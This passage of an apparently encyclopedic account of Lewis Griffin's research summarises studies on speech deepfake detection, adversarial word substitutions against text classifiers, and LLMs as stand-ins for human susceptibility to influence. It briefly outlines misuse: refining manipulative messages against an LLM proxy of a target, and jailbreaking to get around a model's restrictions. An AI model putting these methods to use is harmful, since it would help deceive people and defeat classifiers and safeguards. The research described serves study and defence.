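To find out whether training helps, Mai and colleagues played five labelled deepfakes to half of the participants before the test. The others spent the time listing possible uses of synthetic speech. The researchers scored each answer on both correctness and confidence. A correct answer with a confidence of 7 on a scale from 0 to 9 scored 0.88, while a wrong answer with the same confidence scored 0.12. A pure guess scored 0.5.

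Training raised the average score by only 3.8 percentage points. For a single clip of average length, the predicted score of a trained listener was still about 52%. That score is much lower than the share of correct answers because a correct answer earned less than full marks unless the listener was fully confident. Replaying clips or spending longer on the test didn't raise scores.

Participants explained their judgments by mentioning pauses, intonation and whether the voice sounded natural, but they gave the same kinds of reasons when they were wrong as when they were right. This may help explain why it is hard to teach people to detect speech deepfakes. English speakers mentioned breathing more often, while Mandarin speakers paid more attention to rhythm and fluency.

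Mai and colleagues also compared people with neural networks that detect fake speech. The researchers' measure is 100% if every fake gets a higher suspicion score than every real clip, and 50% if the scores are no better than guessing.

| Who or what judged the clips | Score |
|---|---|
| Individual listeners, untrained | 73.8% |
| Individual listeners, trained | 75.5% |
| Average of many untrained listeners | 95.5% |
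| Average of many trained listeners | 94.0% |
| Detector trained on the same voices and voice generator | 100% |
| Detector trained on other recordings | 25.3% |

The researchers described the crowd's performance as on a par with the best detectors, although those detectors made no errors. The crowd had the advantage of not needing to have heard the same voices before. Detectors trained on other recordings did worse than chance because they often rated real speech as more likely to be fake than fake speech. A fact-checking organisation could ask many people to judge a recording, but the target of a fraudulent phone call has to decide alone. The researchers therefore recommended improving detectors and considered crowds a reasonable measure in the meantime.

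The voice generator was already an older type, so the 73% may overstate how well people would detect the best fakes of 2023. The study used only one speaker per language. The clips also gave no information about who was talking or why, so listeners had less to judge by than a person who knows the supposed caller.

In his public comment on the study, Griffin urged governments and organisations to prepare for misuse of the technology, but also to recognise the "positive possibilities".

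### Growing distrust of real voices

Müller and Choong, of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, later tested people on a much wider range of fakes. Their 1,768 volunteers made 35,532 judgements in an online game with voices from 138 systems. The researchers compared the results with those of a 2021 game that used 13 systems. The table also includes the single-clip results from Griffin's group.

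| Study | Listeners | Fakes identified | Real speech identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 game | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mai and colleagues, 2023 | 260 | 73.0% | 67.8% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

People identified nearly as many fakes in 2026 as in 2021, but they mistook more real recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of all recorded speech, the indirect harm that the workshop paper had described in 2020. The evidence suggests this but does not prove it, because the 2026 game also used new real recordings, which may have been harder to recognise as genuine. The figures from Griffin's group are not directly comparable with the others, because its listeners were paid and received no feedback.

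Detection rates also varied between systems. Listeners identified 75.4% of fakes from one older family of voice generators but 61.3% of those from commercial services. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells one of these services. Players who had completed more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for players in their first five rounds. The game revealed the correct answer after every clip, so feedback may teach people more than the five examples in the 2023 experiment did. However, the players who kept going may have been better listeners from the start.

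## Language models, influence and the present role, 2021 to 2026

Griffin's work on adversarial examples moved from images to text in papers with Maximilian Mozes, of UCL's departments of Computer Science and of Security and Crime Science. Bennett Kleinberg co-wrote most of these papers. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024) lists him in the Department of Methodology and Statistics at Tilburg University, in the Netherlands, and in UCL's Department of Security and Crime Science. The Dawes Centre, which had funded the crime study, also supported much of this research.

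### Detecting altered text

In text, unlike in images, a reader can see every change. Programs that attack text classifiers therefore replace words with near-synonyms to change the classifier's answer while keeping the meaning roughly the same. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that these programs tend to replace common words with rare ones. In film reviews altered by one such program, the new words were typically about a twelfth as common as the old ones, even excluding those that never appeared in the classifier's training texts.

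The detector they published at a conference in 2021 tries to reverse the replacement. It looks up how often each word of a text occurs in the classifier's training data, and replaces each rare word with the most common word of similar meaning. It then runs the classifier on both versions. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer falls by more than a set amount, the detector flags the text as adversarial.

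One test sentence described a film as "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier rated it positive with 99.9% confidence. After an attack program changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", the classifier classified the sentence as negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector changed both words back, and the classifier's confidence that the sentence was negative fell to about 0.1%.

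On full-length film reviews, the detector caught between 76% and 92% of successful adversarial examples, depending on the attack, with a false positive rate of 9.3%. An earlier detector built from two neural networks caught 64% to 88% at almost the same false positive rate. The new detector's advantage was smaller on shorter texts, where it caught 57% to 75% and did slightly worse than the old one against two of the four attacks. A false positive rate of 9.3% is high for everyday use, since a website checking 10,000 genuine reviews would wrongly flag 930.

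An attacker who knew about the detector could choose only substitutes as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, this restriction made the attacks much less successful because it left fewer words to choose from.

### People as attackers

Many machine-made adversarial examples are ungrammatical or change the meaning, which raised the question of whether valid ones are routinely possible. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to try to create them by replacing single words in 170 film reviews. The workers saw how the classifier responded after each change. Four attack programs altered the same reviews, and other people then judged whether each result still expressed the original opinion.

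| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept the opinion | Average queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |

In one successful human attempt, a worker changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "dullest movies" to "simplest movies". The classifier then rated the review positive, while readers still found it very negative. People were less reliable than the best programs, and their valid examples read about as naturally, but they needed far fewer queries, meaning attempts checked against the classifier. The comparison somewhat overstates this advantage, because their screen highlighted the words that most affected the classifier, and the count excludes the queries needed to produce those highlights.

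Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, studied how the workers chose their words. The words they replaced were typically 1.8 times as common as the substitutes, compared with 4.5 to 12 times for the programs, so the frequency-based detector would probably miss more human-written examples than program-written ones. People also chose substitutes closer in meaning than three of the four programs did, and their first few changes had the most effect on the classifier.

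### Language models as stand-ins for people

Griffin and Kleinberg then studied whether large language models (LLMs) can be influenced as people can. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reported two experiments on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Their co-authors were Mozes, Maria Vau, Augustine Mavor-Parker of UCL's computer science department, and Kimberly Mai and Matthew Caldwell, who had worked with Griffin on speech deepfakes and AI crime.

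Experiments on influence are slow and expensive, and ethical rules limit what researchers may do to people. Drug researchers face similar limits and use mice as a model of the human body. Griffin and colleagues proposed using LLMs in the same way, as a model of human psychology. They admitted the idea was bold, since mice share an evolutionary history with people and LLMs do not. But LLMs learn from language that people wrote, and earlier studies had found some human-like patterns in the values and political views LLMs express. Those studies measured views at one moment, whereas Griffin's group wanted to know whether exposure to something persuasive would change an LLM's answers as it changes people's.

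The first experiment tested the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. The researchers wrote 100 varied statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 statements in an exposure phase and 32 in a test phase, with 16 statements appearing in both. Each rating used a six-point scale for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from sad to cheerful). Participants might rate a statement for interest and later for truth, or for the same attribute twice. The design covered every combination, so the researchers could test whether repetition raised only truth ratings or ratings of all kinds.

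In February 2023 the researchers recruited 1,000 people in the UK, and they also simulated 1,000 participants with GPT-3. The model kept no memory between prompts (the text a user gives it), so the test prompt began by listing the earlier statements with the ratings GPT-3 had given them.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared a statement's average rating without exposure, r, with its average rating after exposure, r′:

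r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The offset is the boost for a statement in the middle of the scale. A negative tilt means statements that already seemed true gained less. The table gives the results for truth ratings when the question in the exposure phase was about a different attribute, with 95% confidence intervals for the offset. The last two rows apply the formula to two invented statements.

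| Truth ratings | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.39) | 0.54 (0.22 to 0.95) |
| Tilt | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Rating after exposure if r = 2.5 | 2.91 | 3.22 |
| Rating after exposure if r = 4.5 | 4.61 | 4.86 |

Repetition did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance to a comparable degree. It also did not raise truth ratings when participants had already rated the statement's truth in the exposure phase. Both findings held for people and for GPT-3.

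GPT-3's ratings changed in a similar way to people's, but the ratings themselves often differed. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the maximum of 6 for truth, while people gave it an average of 2. The size of the boost also varied much more between statements in GPT-3 than in people. Because the researchers had written the statements themselves, they were not fully confident that another set would give the same result.

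### Populist framing of news

For the second experiment, Griffin and colleagues simulated a study that Bos and colleagues had run in 2017 with 7,286 people in 15 countries. Participants read a news article predicting a fall in purchasing power. One version was neutral, and the others used populist framing, blaming politicians, immigrants or both for the threat to ordinary citizens. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the article (persuasion) and how willing they were to act on it, for instance by sharing it (mobilisation). They had also answered questions about relative deprivation, the feeling of getting less than they deserve.

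The researchers gave GPT-3 a survey form filled in with an invented person's country, age, politics and sense of deprivation, followed by one version of the article. GPT-3 then produced a rating. The researchers planned to simulate 7,286 people but reached their monthly usage limit after 2,153.

They examined 12 possible effects. Four, all involving deprivation, were absent in both people and GPT-3. The table shows the other eight, in points on a seven-point scale. "None" means the result was not statistically significant.

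| Effect | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians, on persuasion | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Blaming immigrants, on persuasion | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Blaming immigrants, on mobilisation | −0.24 | −1.09 |
| Blaming politicians, on mobilisation | None | +0.46 |
| Extra effect of blaming both, on persuasion | None | +0.54 |
| Extra effect of blaming both, on mobilisation | None | +0.32 |
| Change per point of deprivation in the effect of blaming politicians on mobilisation | +0.06 | None |
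| Change per point of deprivation in the effect of blaming immigrants on mobilisation | +0.09 | None |

The most striking match was that blaming immigrants made the article less persuasive and less mobilising for both GPT-3 and the human participants. Bos and colleagues had predicted the opposite. But they published their findings in 2020, and GPT-3's training text could have included a description of them.

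Even where GPT-3's effects matched people's in direction, they were four to eight times as large. GPT-3 also missed the two ways in which deprivation changed people's responses. One possible reason is that the researchers assigned each simulated person's traits independently, whereas in real people deprivation may go together with other traits, such as political views. GPT-3 did the whole survey in English, while the human participants read it in their own languages.

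### Does a similar answer mean a similar process?

Griffin and colleagues concluded that an LLM can model influence on people, "not perfectly, but well enough to be useful". This conclusion concerns GPT-3's answers, and the paper leaves open how the model produces them. Psychologists usually explain the illusory truth effect by fluency, meaning that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. An LLM's internal activity might contain something equivalent. The model could also be copying a pattern in its training text, where people may treat often-repeated statements as true. Or it may have learned a pattern that was never in the text and happens to resemble the human effect.

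These explanations all predict the same ratings, so researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity or change what it learns from to tell them apart. The tasks also differed somewhat, because people had to remember the statements for several minutes, while GPT-3 had them in its prompt along with its own earlier ratings.

In a later study, Kleinberg and colleagues asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4 to write relationship advice. When the instructions also asked them to make the text seem human, readers' ratings of how human the advice seemed rose by 39% for GPT-4 but by only 3% for people. Kleinberg and colleagues note that researchers who study machine behaviour are careful not to infer inner processes from it.

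Drug tests on mice are informative about people partly because the two species share much of their physiology. If an LLM produces human-like answers in a different way from people, matching their responses to one kind of influence gives little reason to expect a match for another. Researchers would have to check each new use against human data, which would reduce the savings in time and money. The missing effects of deprivation suggest that such checks are necessary.

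### Tests on newer models

OpenAI has since deprecated the version of GPT-3 that Griffin's group used. In September 2026, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user and read five short feeds, all of which contained one particular statement. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

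| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | No significant change | No significant change | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues found an illusory truth effect in Gemma, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attributed Qwen's results to mere exposure, in which familiarity raises ratings of every kind. GPT-5-nano, the only OpenAI model of the four, showed no truth effect. Even Gemma did not fully reproduce the 2023 pattern, in which only truth ratings rose. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements did, so the different setting may explain part of the difference from the 2023 results.

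Other kinds of social influence do affect newer models. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted a classic experiment in which people give a wrong answer because everyone before them has given it. They tested four families of models on questions that the models had answered correctly when asked alone. All the models sometimes switched to the majority's wrong answer, and they did so more often when they had been less confident at first, just as people conform more when they are unsure. Models with extra training to follow instructions conformed less, which suggests that a model's susceptibility depends partly on its training.

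Larger models may differ from people because they weigh evidence more systematically. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play the court in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecution revealed its evidence over three rounds, and the model updated its belief about the defendant's guilt. Without special instructions, large models such as GPT-5 came fairly close to Bayesian updating, which means changing a belief by as much as probability theory says the evidence warrants. People often depart from this, for example by sticking too closely to their earlier beliefs. The large models could imitate such biases when given equations describing them, but smaller models often could not without further training.

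The GPT-3 findings therefore do not generally apply to newer models. The illusory truth effect varies from one small model to another, and Bouleimen and colleagues did not test large ones. None of these three studies repeated the populist framing experiment. Anyone using an LLM in place of people would need to test that model on the kind of influence in question.

### Illicit uses of language models

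Griffin and colleagues also considered how someone could misuse their idea by generating manipulative messages with one program, testing them on an LLM that stands in for the target, and refining them far faster than experiments on people would allow. They thought the possible harms of better methods of influence outweighed the benefits, but pointed out that abandoning the research could leave people less able to detect such methods and defend against them.

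*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys a wider range of risks. Griffin wrote it with Mozes, Kleinberg and Xuanli He of UCL's computer science department. The survey divides the research into three areas. Threats are harmful activities that LLMs can assist, including fraud, malware and misinformation. Prevention measures include filtering what a model produces and training it to refuse harmful requests. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in these measures that make the threats possible again. One is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's restrictions.

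Only 3 of the 15 papers on vulnerabilities had passed peer review, compared with 20 of 42 on prevention and 27 of 36 on threats. The survey also discussed the prospect of models that tailor their output to individuals and of growing public distrust of digital media. It cited the influence study as a reason to worry more about propaganda.

### Present role

Griffin was a professor by 2020. The August 2023 survey lists his department as Computer Science at UCL. The database page *Lewis D. Griffin* has, among its last papers, one from 2023 on the limits of a technique for finding anomalies in tables of data. A list of the same title on the mathematics portal MaRDI, which is marked as incomplete, has a paper from October 2023 on working out where neurons lie in an artificial network from their activity.

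The latest dated evidence of Griffin's involvement in research is from September 2026. Bouleimen and colleagues used the 100 statements with permission and thanked Griffin for advice and questions throughout their study. Their acknowledgement gives no title or employer for Griffin, whose current post, teaching and students remain unconfirmed.
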